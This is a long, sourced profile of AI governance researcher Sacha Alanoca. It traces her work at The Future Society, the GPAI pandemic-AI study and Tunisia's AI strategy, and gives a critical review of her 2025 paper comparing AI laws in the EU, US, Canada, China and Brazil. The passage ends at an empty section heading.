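# Sacha Alanoca: from The Future Society to AI governance research at Stanford

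## Education, posts and current role

Sacha Alanoca is an AI governance researcher and a doctoral student in communication at Stanford University. AI governance covers the rules, institutions and practices, binding or not, that steer how people build and use AI. Alanoca worked at The Future Society, a think tank that advises governments and international bodies on AI policy, and then took a Master in Public Administration at Harvard. In 2025 she co-wrote an academic paper comparing AI laws in five jurisdictions and a newspaper article arguing that the United States regulates AI more than it admits.

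Alanoca's career has moved from soft law to hard law. Soft law is guidance without legal force, such as national strategies, statements of principle and voluntary commitments. Hard law is binding, and breaking it can bring a penalty or an order to stop. Under the European Union's AI Act, which is hard law, a company that uses AI in a prohibited way risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Alanoca started out working on ethical guidelines and a national strategy, and later turned to binding rules, first in a post connected with the AI Act and then in her doctorate.

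Most of the public evidence about these posts comes from short biographies that employers, event hosts and award organisers put online. These biographies usually come from the person they describe, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent accounts. They also become outdated. Universidad Francisco Marroquín's *Sacha Alanoca*, a speaker page for an October 2024 technology conference, has the label "AI Governance Harvard & Stanford", but its text describes her as still working at The Future Society, a job she left before she went to Harvard, and working on Tunisia's AI strategy.

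### The Future Society and earlier work

In *Sacha Alanoca*, a first-person statement on Stanford's graduate education site, Alanoca dates her research on AI governance from 2018 but names no employer for that year. Her earliest post with a firm date is from 2019, when the International Literature Festival Berlin invited her as a guest. In its own *Sacha Alanoca*, the festival introduced her as an AI policy researcher at The Future Society, which began at Harvard's school of government, the Kennedy School. She was working on a review of where published AI ethics guidelines converge and a survey of policy and industry leaders about which principles work. The festival also listed her interests as data governance, privacy, and the effects of algorithmic bias on minorities and on ideas of free will.

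She held several jobs before that one, all undated. *Sacha Alanoca*, a biography from NIC.br, the organisation that runs Brazil's internet domain, mentions bluenove, a company that makes "collective intelligence" software, which gathers and combines the views of large groups. It also mentions a post in Paris at the Development Centre of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards) and posts at unnamed think tanks in Brazil and Chile. These jobs fit her later work, since Brazil is one of the five jurisdictions in her doctoral research and her newest paper is about public participation in Brazil and Chile.

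At The Future Society she became Senior AI Policy Researcher and Head of Community Development. As a researcher, she also managed projects, and her work included Tunisia's strategy and the use of AI in the pandemic response. As head of community development, she ran a network of more than 60 outside advisers and affiliates from universities, policy and industry, whose subjects ranged from AI for development to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or near-extinction). The year she left is not public. S.T.O.P.'s *Sacha Alanoca*, a staff biography from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against government surveillance, places the job before Harvard and mentions a 2022 award, so it dates from 2022 or later.

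### The "expert" roles at the OECD and GPAI

Later biographies often call Alanoca an "expert" for OECD.AI, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), or both. The OECD launched OECD.AI, its AI Policy Observatory, in 2020 to track national AI policies and convene specialists. GPAI is an intergovernmental initiative that fifteen founding members launched in June 2020 to bring governments and experts together on AI policy, with a secretariat at the OECD. It cannot make law, but its experts write reports and run projects that governments may use or ignore.

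In July 2024, GPAI's members and the OECD agreed to merge the partnership with the OECD's own AI work. The combined programme of 44 countries kept the GPAI name, but GPAI is no longer the separate body it was when its early experts served.

The OECD role is the better documented of the two. OECD.AI's *Sacha Alanoca*, a profile on the observatory's own site from her time at The Future Society, lists her as a "ONE AI Member" under civil society. ONE AI is the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, an informal group from government, business, universities and civil society that advises the organisation. Its members are not OECD staff, and governments make the decisions. "Expert for OECD.AI" is therefore a fair description if it means membership of an advisory network. It is less clear whether she is still a member. IAPP's *Sacha Alanoca*, a 2025 speaker biography from an association of privacy professionals,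 describes the role as past, while The Org's *Sacha Alanoca*, an undated entry in a commercial directory, describes it as current.

The evidence is weaker for GPAI. IAPP calls her an expert for the partnership, but S.T.O.P. mentions only the OECD role. The observatory's profile makes a more specific and modest claim, that she led a publication for GPAI, *Responsible AI in Pandemic Response*. That is real work for GPAI, but a think tank's researcher can do it without being personally appointed. In *Nicolas Miailhe*, the founder of The Future Society calls himself an "appointed expert" to GPAI, names the committee he co-chairs there, on climate action and biodiversity, and claims the same status in an OECD expert group. Alanoca's biographies from the OECD, IAPP and S.T.O.P. neither call her "appointed" nor name a committee. She may still have been appointed, since IAPP's phrase would fit that.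 On present evidence, "contributor" is the safer term, and it covers what the sources support.

### Harvard and two summer posts

Alanoca went from The Future Society to the Harvard Kennedy School, where she studied for the Master in Public Administration as a John F. Kennedy Fellow. S.T.O.P. describes her there as co-chair of the school's AI and Emerging Tech Caucus and as an "AI Leader Fellow" with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Women in Tech's *Sacha Alanoca*, an award profile from the same period, gives the Berkman Klein title as "AI Leader", and The Org gives it as "Graduate Researcher". S.T.O.P. lists the fellowship among her student activities on campus, which suggests an affiliation alongside the degree rather than a staff job. The Org also lists her as a teaching fellow at Harvard but gives no course or year.

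The dates of her degree can only be inferred. An undated Women in Tech profile describes her as still studying for it, and IAPP dates her award from that organisation to 2023, so she was probably a student that year. She had finished by 2025, according to her IAPP biography. She was named on the "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" list for 2022. IAPP says she also won the title of most "Disruptive Woman in Tech" in America for 2023, but the Women in Tech profile does not call her the winner.

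S.T.O.P. lists her as a former summer researcher but doesn't give the year or the project. The job shows an interest in how states use AI, whereas her think-tank work had mostly concerned advising them.

The post at the European Commission matters more to her later research but is less well documented. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. IAPP says Alanoca worked on "the AI Act at the European Commission", which could mean anything from drafting articles to taking notes. Only The Org, a third-party directory, is more specific, listing her as "Summer Researcher with the EU AI Act team". The directory is weak evidence on its own, but the entry is plausible because a summer post suits a master's student and people seldom understate their own titles. If it is right, she spent some weeks or months supporting a team of officials, and the sources don't support calling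 her one of the law's drafters.

The missing year also matters because the EU adopted the Act in 2024. She would have worked on a text still under negotiation if her summer there came before then, and on putting the law into effect if it came later. The S.T.O.P. and Women in Tech profiles, both from her time as a master's student, don't mention the Commission, so she may have gone to Brussels after they were published, though short biographies omit things for many reasons.

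The biographies from Stanford, IAPP, S.T.O.P., the OECD and NIC.br also do not name her first degree or give the years of her Harvard degree. Stanford's communication department links to a CV beside her name. The CV may give these details and her exact title at the Commission, but it has not yet been checked.

### The Stanford doctorate

*Doctoral Students*, the Stanford University communication department's list for its Journalism, Media and Culture track, includes Alanoca and describes research on how AI governance and regulation might reduce the inequalities and power imbalances that algorithmic systems drive. Other students on the track study surveillance in care work, the history of computing, and trust in the digital public sphere. Comparing laws is another way to study who holds power over a technology and who has to live with it.

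Her start date at Stanford is uncertain. The label "Harvard & Stanford" on the October 2024 conference page suggests that she had moved by then, but it is weak evidence because the page's biography is outdated. IAPP calls her a doctoral researcher at Stanford in 2025. Stanford University's *Angele Christin*, a faculty profile with courses for 2025–26, lists her among Christin's students, so her enrolment that academic year is fairly certain.

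Angèle Christin is an associate professor of communication and a senior fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Her profile lists Alanoca under "Doctoral (Program)" and has a separate heading for students whose dissertations Christin reads, so she can be called Alanoca's adviser in the doctoral programme, but not yet her dissertation supervisor. Christin studies what algorithms do inside workplaces and institutions. In her book *Metrics at Work* (2020), she compared how American and French journalists interpreted web traffic figures, and found that the same kind of number affected the news differently in the two countries. She has also published on the people who try to carry out AI ethics inside organisations. Alanoca's research is on law rather than newsrooms, but she also compares how different countries handle a similar technology.

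In her statement for Stanford's graduate education site, Alanoca says her doctoral research compares emerging AI regulations in the United States, the European Union, China, Brazil and Canada, among other places, to find overlaps and blind spots. She is using the comparison to build a framework that could help lawmakers, companies, civil society groups and the general public navigate the rules.

Alanoca's project responds to three concerns. She wants ordinary people, and not only technology executives, to have a say in making AI rules, and she studies how civil society can play a larger part. She also wants to reduce AI's environmental footprint, including the electricity and water that data centres consume. Finally, she worries that countries will adopt incompatible rules that make cooperation harder. Her statement ends with a political commitment to public accountability over corporate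 power, so it describes her aims as well as her methods.

Two of these aims can conflict. If the public in Brazil and the public in Canada each had real influence over their country's AI law, the two laws would probably differ more, because people in the two countries want different things. Alanoca does not address this conflict in her short text for a general audience. Her framework offers a partial solution, because a shared vocabulary for comparing laws lets countries see where they differ and perhaps cooperate without first agreeing on a single set of rules.

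The concern with fragmentation led to the 2025 paper on comparing AI laws. The article on American regulation appeared in *The Guardian* that October, and Harvard Law School's profile of Alanoca's co-author, Maroussia Lévesque, lists it among Lévesque's representative publications. Going by their titles, neither work is about the environment.

Her newest known work is a paper on public participation in AI governance, written with José Guridi and Thay Graciano, that draws lessons from Brazil and Chile. Guridi (2025), in *Participatory AI Governance*, announced in December 2025 that the second Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium had accepted it. Guridi is a doctoral candidate in information science at Cornell. According to Stanford University's *Doctoral Students* list, Graciano is a fellow student of Alanoca's who works on deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss a policy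 question at length before giving their views. The symposium is a place to present research and case studies on public participation in developing and governing AI, held at the same time as the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, according to the Social Science Research Council's *PAIRS*.

Guridi's *News & Updates* page lists a preview talk that he and Alanoca gave in January 2026. The page runs to March but does not list the symposium itself, so the talk is the last dated record of the project. Nothing from 2026 indicates a new post for Alanoca, and the Stanford doctorate remains her most recent known position.

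## Projects at The Future Society

Alanoca was an AI policy researcher at The Future Society, an independent non-profit, by 2019. She was a Senior AI Policy Researcher by July 2020, according to the credits of EY's *Bridging AI's trust gaps*, and later also Head of Community Development. Her OECD.AI profile mentions research on independent audits of AI systems and on the AI Civic Forum, a "civic empowerment" platform, but doesn't describe her part in either. Three other projects are better documented: a survey on ethical principles, a national strategy for Tunisia and a study of AI tools for fighting COVID-19.

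### The survey on AI ethics guidelines

When Alanoca appeared at the Berlin literature festival in 2019, she was very probably working on *Bridging AI's trust gaps*, a report that the accounting and consulting firm EY published with The Future Society. The report combines a review of guidelines with a survey, as does the project described in her festival biography. EY and The Future Society ran the survey in late 2019 and early 2020. No source explicitly says that the two projects are the same, but The Future Society is unlikely to have run two such surveys at once.

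The report credits Alanoca, Adriana Bora, Arohi Jain and Yolanda Lannquist as The Future Society's research and content team. EY's team was Ben Falk, Gautam Jaggi and Prianka Srinivasan. Alanoca is listed first among her colleagues, but the list is alphabetical and doesn't show who did which part.

Governments, companies, universities and other groups had published more than 100 sets of AI ethics guidelines since 2016, by EY's count. The researchers reviewed some of the best known, including those of the OECD, Google, Microsoft and the European Commission's expert group, and interviewed specialists. From this they drew up a list of 11 principles, such as privacy, fairness and explainability (a person's right to understand how an AI system reached a decision). Because most people will endorse every principle on a list like that, the survey asked respondents to rank the five that mattered most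 for each of 12 uses of AI, including self-driving cars and hiring software. A first choice earned five points and a fifth choice one, and the researchers averaged the points. Respondents included 71 policymakers and 284 companies in 55 countries.

On facial recognition at airport and hotel check-ins, the policymakers put fairness and privacy far ahead of everything else, while the companies spread their points almost evenly. EY concluded that policymakers had "a clear vision" and companies did not. Some of that contrast may come from sample size, because an average of only 25 policymakers answered for each use, against 92 companies, and averages from small groups vary more. The "policymakers" included outside experts who influence policy as well as legislators and regulators.

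EY also argued that companies focused too much on issues that existing law already covered, especially privacy. Companies did rank privacy first for seven of the 12 uses, while policymakers did so for only two. But policymakers placed it in the top three for 11 uses and companies for 10, so the two groups disagreed less about privacy than EY's argument suggests. EY's press release for the launch (2020) listed privacy, fairness, innovation and access to data as four areas of disagreement.

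The groups disagreed more sharply about who should make the rules. Two-thirds of policymakers expected an intergovernmental organisation to lead a joint framework for governing AI, and 6% expected the private sector to lead it, compared with 38% of companies. Some 59% of companies thought self-regulation was better than government regulation, while 63% of policymakers disagreed. Most companies expected countries to converge on one universal set of principles, while most policymakers expected common standards that each country would carry out in its own way.

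The report recommended a mix of government rules, industry standards and company codes, with third parties checking compliance and perhaps awarding a label like Fairtrade's. EY sells assurance services, so it had a commercial interest in third-party checks. Alanoca's later research is mainly about government rules.

### Tunisia's AI strategy

The only sources for Alanoca's part in Tunisia's national AI strategy are biographies. Her OECD.AI profile says she worked with the Tunisian government and GIZ, Germany's state-owned development agency, to draw up the strategy. It also lists the pandemic study, delivered in November 2020, as recent work, which puts the Tunisian project at around 2021. Her biography at S.T.O.P., written when she was at Harvard, makes the stronger claim that she "coordinated the development" of the strategy. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* repeats this claim in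 nearly the same words, so it probably comes from the same text and does not count as independent confirmation.

"Coordinated" could mean that she managed The Future Society's contribution or that she ran the whole national process. The first is more likely, because she worked for an outside adviser and several ministries had a stake in the strategy. She also did not start the process, since Tunisia's research promotion agency (ANPR) already had a text titled *National AI Strategy* online by September 2018.

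The biographies do not identify who commissioned The Future Society or name her colleagues on the project. GIZ is a plausible funder. GIZ's *Digitalzentrum Tunesien* counts 14 projects under German technical cooperation and calls the agency an important partner in Tunisia's digital transformation.

It is also unclear how the team prepared the strategy and what it proposed. The closest published match is the *Tunisia AI Roadmap* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of national policies for a plan that ran from 2021 to 2025. The Ministry of Industry, Mines and Energy, the national research and innovation programme and the public procurement authority were responsible for the plan. It was non-binding and aimed to teach people what AI can do and how it might change their jobs, build skills and computing infrastructure, open up data, and run pilot projects in government and business. The OECD's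 list of *AI initiatives from Tunisia* also gives 2021 as the starting year for a draft law to protect algorithms as intellectual property and a plan to help start-ups win public contracts.

The Future Society may have worked on the Roadmap. The dates fit, and GIZ worked with the industry ministry on chatbots for public agencies under the Roadmap. But the database entry mentions neither The Future Society nor Alanoca, and Tunisian ministers still considered a national strategy unfinished. In February 2022, the ministers for technology, industry, the economy and higher education signed an agreement on a strategy and a plan for its deployment, according to Managers' *La Tunisie prépare sa stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle* (2022). The agreement covered open data, rules on personal data, and digital projects in health, education and the environment.

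More than two years later, Tunisia still had no strategy in operation. In November 2024, the communications technology minister, Sofiene Hemissi, said that Tunisia planned to implement one (Njoya, 2024, *Tunisia Announces New Digital Transformation and AI Strategy*). Alanoca's project may have produced the Roadmap, which the government published and the OECD now lists as complete. If the project was a separate national strategy, Tunisia had probably not put it into effect by the end of 2024. In either case, the evidence shows only that Alanoca helped to prepare a national AI strategy for Tunisia.

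### AI tools for pandemic response

Alanoca's role is clearest in the pandemic project. GPAI's *Responsible AI in Pandemic Response* names her as project manager of The Future Society's team. Samuel Curtis was lead analyst and Nicolas Miailhe research director. Niki Iliadis, Durria Rubat and Ajit Joakar were analysts, and Suzanne Bays and Sarah Cairns-Smith were advisers. According to her OECD.AI profile, Alanoca "led" the publication. That is fair if it means she ran the project, though Curtis's and Miailhe's titles suggest that they were in charge of the analysis and the research. The acknowledgments list GPAI's own experts separately, and she is not among them, so this job does not explain why her IAPP biography calls her a GPAI expert.

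In the summer of 2020, GPAI formed a subgroup on AI and the pandemic, whose members wanted a catalogue of existing tools in time for a December summit. According to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), the subgroup received five bids, chose The Future Society as its contractor on 5 October and had the final report seven weeks later, on 23 November.

Members of the subgroup had already suggested initiatives in a survey in September, and the analysts found others through websites, press coverage and published research. They set aside projects that described their technology too vaguely, or that used statistical simulation which arguably did not meet the OECD's definition of AI. By late November the catalogue held 93 initiatives from 20 countries and regions:

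| Type of initiative | Number | What the analysts did next |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools and applications | 65 | Scored them |
| Platforms for sharing data or organising research | 19 | Scored them |
| Ethical and policy frameworks | 8 | Catalogued them only |
| Governance mechanisms | 1 | Catalogued it only |

Sixty of the 93 dealt with society-wide problems such as forecasting outbreaks or countering misinformation. Another 18 were clinical, and 15 concerned biological research, including drug discovery.

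The report acknowledges that the catalogue leaned towards projects its compilers already knew or could read about in their own languages. New Zealand was one of the four best-represented countries, and two members of the subgroup worked at universities there. The report is inconsistent about China, saying in one passage that the catalogue contains very few Chinese initiatives and in another that China is among the four largest sources.

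To choose the most promising initiatives, pairs of AI policy researchers and medical experts gave each of the 84 tools and platforms one score from 1 to 5 for relevance to this pandemic and future ones, and another for availability, adoption and feasibility combined. The team shortlisted the 30 with the highest averages and added six to cover kinds of work missing from the top 30. It then studied all 36 through desk research, questionnaires and interviews with project leaders, also considering diversity, credibility, compatibility with other systems, and whether GPAI's help would make a difference.

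The team had planned to use two further criteria, one on data access and legal compliance and one on alignment with the OECD's AI principles, but dropped both because many projects were too new or had published too little. This is a serious gap in a study of "responsible" AI, since those criteria would have tested most directly whether the tools were responsible. The shortlist is better evidence of which projects looked useful in late 2020 than of which were responsible.

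The Future Society also had a conflict of interest, because it was one of the organisations behind CAIAC, a platform for making sense of pandemic information and one of the 36. The report discloses the connection and presents CAIAC as a good example of collaboration, but its account of the scoring mentions no rule to keep the organisation's staff from assessing their own project. GPAI's co-chairs did stress that the catalogue was not a competition.

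The team associated four factors with the success of the shortlisted projects: open data and methods, the use of AI to speed up overloaded processes, collaboration across fields, and techniques that people could reuse in later pandemics. The evidence for these is thin because the researchers did not compare the shortlisted projects with failed ones. They had also already given points for relevance to future pandemics, so they were bound to find reusable techniques in the projects they shortlisted.

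The interviews about obstacles are more informative. Developers of software for reading lung scans said they could not retrain their algorithms on a new dataset until American regulators approved it, which could take up to a month. Others did not know how thoroughly different countries' laws required them to disguise patients' identities. Data were scarce, and chest X-rays came mostly from the United States and Europe, which could make diagnoses less accurate elsewhere. Public trust was a problem for COVI, a Canadian contact-tracing app. It used machine learning to estimate each user's risk of infection, which required more sensitive data than most such apps needed, so fewer people accepted it. In Mexico, the makers of a diagnostic tool could not persuade local hospitals that it would save doctors time.

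The team made four recommendations to the subgroup:

- help to develop a global framework for governing health data;
- support a single online portal for pandemic research, data, models and funding;
- work on public acceptance of vaccines and AI tools;
- set up small task forces to carry out the rest.

The report attributes some of the resistance to contact-tracing apps to fear of mass surveillance, yet its advice on public acceptance includes tools that would scrape the web to monitor how people feel about vaccination. People who already distrust the apps might well see that as more surveillance.

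Members of the subgroup then rated the proposals, and 13 of the 21 had replied by 27 November. The subgroup's three priorities were the health data framework, public education about tools such as contact-tracing apps, and ways of supporting individual projects directly. The portal was not among them. GPAI set up a follow-up project meant to turn the catalogue into a regularly updated repository and to evaluate between one and three of the most promising initiatives. No source shows that GPAI adopted the global health data framework.

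The S.T.O.P. biography also credits Alanoca with "scientific and policy papers" on subjects such as AI tools for pandemic response. The GPAI study explains the mention of policy papers, but no scientific paper by her on the pandemic is known. Before the pandemic, she co-wrote a journal article, *AI for Sustainable Development Goals* (Miailhe, Hodes and colleagues, 2019), as the fifth of six authors. The article uses case studies to show how AI could help or hinder progress towards the goals, which are the United Nations' targets on matters such as poverty, health and the environment. It calls for partnerships that include the public as well as governments and companies, and suggests that new international initiatives, including a shared framework for access to data, could test the idea.

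## A taxonomy for comparing AI laws in five jurisdictions

Alanoca was worried about incompatible AI laws, so she wrote *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) with Shira Gur-Arieh, Tom Zick and Kevin Klyman for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The paper presents a taxonomy, a fixed set of headings for describing any AI law, and uses it to compare texts from the European Union, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil.

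In September 2025 Gur-Arieh was a doctoral candidate in law at Harvard and Zick was director of responsible AI at the financial firm Charles Schwab, according to IAPP's *Beyond Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), the programme entry for their talk with Alanoca. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center funded the project and gave it early support, so the work probably began before Alanoca moved to Stanford. The paper doesn't list what each of the four contributed.

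### The complaint about "AI regulation"

Governments use the phrase "AI regulation" for very different things. In 2023 the British government set out a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" that created no binding duties and proposed no bill. The EU's AI Act, which is also called AI regulation, carries heavy fines.

Alanoca and her co-authors think this looseness does harm in three ways. People who mistake voluntary guidance for law may trust AI products more than they should. Countries with very different ideas of regulation may find it harder to cooperate. And civil society groups that can't tell which proposals matter may stay out of the debate, which makes regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it, more likely.

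The paper contains no survey or other evidence that people mistake guidance for law, so false confidence is a plausible but unmeasured harm. Cooperation is fragmented mostly because the laws differ, and a clearer vocabulary would expose those differences without removing them.

Still, much of what governments publish about AI has no legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The sample includes the EU, Canada and Brazil but not the United States or China.

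### How the team coded the laws

The team chose texts for their legal weight, variety and international influence, and left out countries that had only principles or guidelines. The five texts were:

- the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024;
- US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023;
- Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill introduced in June 2022;
- China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, adopted in July 2023;
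- Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate approved in December 2024.

The researchers interviewed regulators and independent experts, drafted a list of metrics and revised it after feedback. They then read each text, filled in an entry for every metric and met regularly to settle disagreements. Designers turned the results into an interactive visualisation for people without legal training.

The acknowledgments thank fifteen experts, but the paper doesn't give the number of interviews or the questions asked. Comments from two of the fifteen, Florence G'Sell and Maroussia Lévesque, were a useful check but not an independent one, because the paper cites their studies throughout and Lévesque co-wrote the *Guardian* article with Alanoca.

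The taxonomy has eleven metrics. This table explains each one and shortens the team's entries for the EU and American texts:

| Metric | What it records | EU AI Act | US Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Whether the text has become law | Adopted in 2024 | Issued in 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Novelty | Whether it is new law or adapts old law | New law | Uses agencies' existing powers |
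| Maturity of the digital legal landscape | How developed the surrounding digital law is | Very mature | No federal law aimed at AI |
| Reach | Whether it covers industry, government or individuals | Industry and government | Mainly federal agencies, with one direct duty on industry |
| Enforcement | Reporting, outside audits, agencies, liability and "sandboxes" (supervised trials) | Incident reports, a new AI Office, existing authorities and sandboxes | Continuing reports on the largest models, existing agencies, no sandboxes |
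| Sanctions | Criminal charges, fines and orders to stop | Fines and orders to stop | None of its own |
| Operationalisation | Technical standards, audits and expert staff | European standards, periodic audits and a scientific panel | Standards without legal force, and AI officers in agencies |
| International cooperation | Fit with international frameworks | Uses the OECD's definition of AI | Not aligned |
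| Stakeholder consultation | Whether civil society and companies took part | Both, with unclear influence | Both, but only indirectly |
| Regulatory approach | Rules before release (ex ante) or remedies after harm (ex post) | High ex ante, medium ex post | Ex ante duties for the largest models, indirect liability |
| Regulation layer | Whether the rules target a technology or its uses | Both | Technology |

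The order's direct duty on industry depended on computing power. It applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could also be put to seriously dangerous uses. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). These figures were interim until the Commerce Department set its own. Companies whose models exceeded the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

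The paper's appendix gives this threshold in floating-point operations per second, which is a speed. The order's threshold is the total number of operations in a training run, however long it takes. The order uses a per-second figure only for computing clusters, which their owners had to report if capacity reached 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations.

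The main text also says that the order made safety tests mandatory before release. But the section with the threshold requires companies to report test results, without making a model's release depend on them. The appendix more accurately describes the order as aimed mainly at federal agencies. AGORA, a separate database of AI policy documents, classifies it the same way in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

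The EU also uses a computing threshold, set at a tenth of the American figure. As Schwab and colleagues note, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", which triggers extra duties. The taxonomy classifies both texts as targeting technology but doesn't measure how many models each one covers.

### What the comparison found

The team ranked the EU and China as having the most mature digital law, because both already had rules on personal data, online content and copyright. Brazil and Canada came in the middle, with general privacy laws but gaps elsewhere. The United States came last, since it has federal rules for health, financial and children's data but no general privacy law. The ranking measures how much dedicated digital law a country has, so a country that relies on general law and lawsuits will score low even if those protect people well.

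The EU, Canada and Brazil lean towards horizontal regulation, in which one law covers AI across many sectors. Each text sorts AI systems by risk or impact and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. The United States leans towards vertical regulation, with separate rules for each sector. Its employment regulator, for example, has explained how hiring software could break disability law. China is in between, with a single internet regulator issuing separate rules for recommendation algorithms and generated content.

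*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) had already divided countries along similar lines, tentatively grouping China with the United States and Britain. The abstract of Alanoca's paper lists horizontal or sectoral coverage among its "essential metrics", but this coverage is not one of the eleven.

The AI Act is the clearest example of ex ante regulation, because providers of high-risk systems must show compliance before putting the systems on the market. China requires security assessments and registration before public release. The United States has traditionally relied on ex post remedies such as lawsuits and penalties for unfair business practices, and Executive Order 14110 added some ex ante duties. The authors see a growing case for ex ante rules because AI systems are so opaque that an injured person may struggle to prove who was at fault.

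Rules can also be application-focused, covering uses such as hiring, or technology-focused, covering types of model. The EU's first draft in 2021 was application-focused and banned uses such as social scoring. After generative AI spread in late 2022, negotiators added duties for general-purpose models. The authors call this combination a hybrid and put Canada and Brazil in the same group. They class the United States and China as technology-focused.

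The authors describe enforcement as most centralised in China, largely centralised in the EU and Canada, and decentralised in the United States and Brazil. "Largely centralised" is a doubtful label for the EU, because its AI Office leads on general-purpose models but national authorities also enforce the AI Act. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the Office, the European Commission and national bodies share enforcement.

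Participation was among the hardest things to assess, because governments rarely explain how consultation changed a law. In Canada, 216 of the 253 stakeholders consulted on Bill C-27, or 85%, came from business, according to a preliminary analysis by Andrew Clement. The bill included privacy law as well as the AI act, so the figure doesn't isolate consultation on the AI act. It also shows who had access to officials rather than whose advice they followed.

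The paper also describes how capture might work. Lobbyists could get a product taken off the high-risk list, have a computing threshold set just above the models already on sale, or influence the technical standards that turn a law's principles into specific requirements. Governments could make this harder by publishing the ratio of public to private contributors and paying civil society groups for their time.

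The paper uses China to challenge the idea that countries must choose between regulation and innovation. China has strict AI rules, which the paper acknowledges may serve censorship, and has also produced the DeepSeek models and many AI patents. This shows that strict rules and innovation can coexist, but it doesn't show whether the rules held Chinese companies back, because nobody knows how those companies would have done without them.

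By mid-2026 the leading Chinese models were about three to eight months behind the best closed American ones, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, though American chip export controls may explain part of the gap. China's rules also apply mainly to services for the public, so they may constrain what companies release more than what their researchers can build.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

Only two of the five texts, the EU's and China's, were binding law when the paper came out in May 2025. President Trump had revoked the American order in January, Canada's bill had stalled, and Brazil's was before the Chamber of Deputies. The paper discloses this, listing the Canadian bill as pending in its main text and as stalled in a footnote and the appendix.

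But the authors also say they focus "exclusively on binding legal instruments", and a bill isn't binding until it becomes law. Treating bills as hard law is a milder version of the confusion they criticise. Their selection rule did allow for laws "nearing implementation", which was a fair description of Brazil's bill but proved wrong for Canada's.

The coding is also hard to check. The authors say they kept only metrics that people could assess "without excessive discretion", but neither the main text nor the appendix reports how often coders working independently agreed. This omission matters most for regulatory approach, which the appendix rates "high" or "medium" without defining either word. The EU, Canada and Brazil all get the same pair of ratings, so the metric doesn't distinguish between three quite different texts.

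Some entries contradict each other:

- The main text calls Canada's approach a hybrid, while the appendix says that the bill does not directly target types of technology. The appendix may describe the original bill and the main text later proposals.
- The appendix quotes a power in Canada's bill to order independent audits, then says under another metric that the bill does not directly address auditing.
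- The main text says it is unclear whether a Brazilian authority could penalise companies, but the appendix lists fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of turnover.
- The appendix says that the AI Act does not explicitly mention third-party audits, yet it also quotes the Act's rule on periodic audits by "notified bodies", which are outside organisations that check high-risk systems.

Three of these four concern auditing or penalties, which are central to whether a law has any force. Auditing comes under both enforcement and operationalisation, which probably caused some of the trouble.

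The authors prefer hybrid rules, which they call more flexible and comprehensive. A sensible argument for them is that a law on hiring software won't cover a powerful model that helps someone plan a cyberattack, and a computing threshold won't cover a small, biased hiring tool. But the paper has no data on harms prevented, compliance costs or enforcement, and the authors accept that the effectiveness of the EU and Brazilian models remains untested. Their comparison supports the claim that hybrid laws cover more, but it doesn't show that they work better.

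### Whether the categories outlast the laws

The authors expected the objection that their examples would go out of date. They replied that the categories matter more than the particular laws, and that the taxonomy "can resist time and political change". The five texts have since changed enough to test that claim.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI in employment, education and law enforcement among the stand-alone systems.

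The amendment also made some rules stricter. It added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. It gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

The taxonomy handles the amendment badly and needs a metric for when each duty starts to apply. The Act's status was "adopted" before the amendment and still is. Its ex ante requirements would presumably still count as "high", even though companies do not yet have to meet many of them.

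The taxonomy does better with the United States. The order that replaced Biden's required officials to review everything the government had done under his (Federal Register, 2025). In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and covers models based on their ability to carry out cyber operations (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

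In the taxonomy's terms, the new American policy still focuses on technology and acts before release, but it no longer has legal force. This description is clear and useful, but the comparison covers only hard law, so it would exclude the voluntary scheme.

China has kept its 2023 measures and added to them. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025 and AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026, but China still had no general AI law by mid-August, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Recoding only the 2023 measures would miss these additions.

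Canada's bill never became law. Brazil's was still with the Chamber of Deputies in May 2025, and Schwab and colleagues describe the country as still "legislating" in August 2026, which suggests the bill had not passed. They also found that, as of the end of July 2026, neither Canada, Brazil nor any other jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

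The taxonomy's categories have therefore lasted better than its entries. The categories still describe the main differences between countries, but they don't cover delays within a law or changes made through other laws.

### Other frameworks and the paper's use

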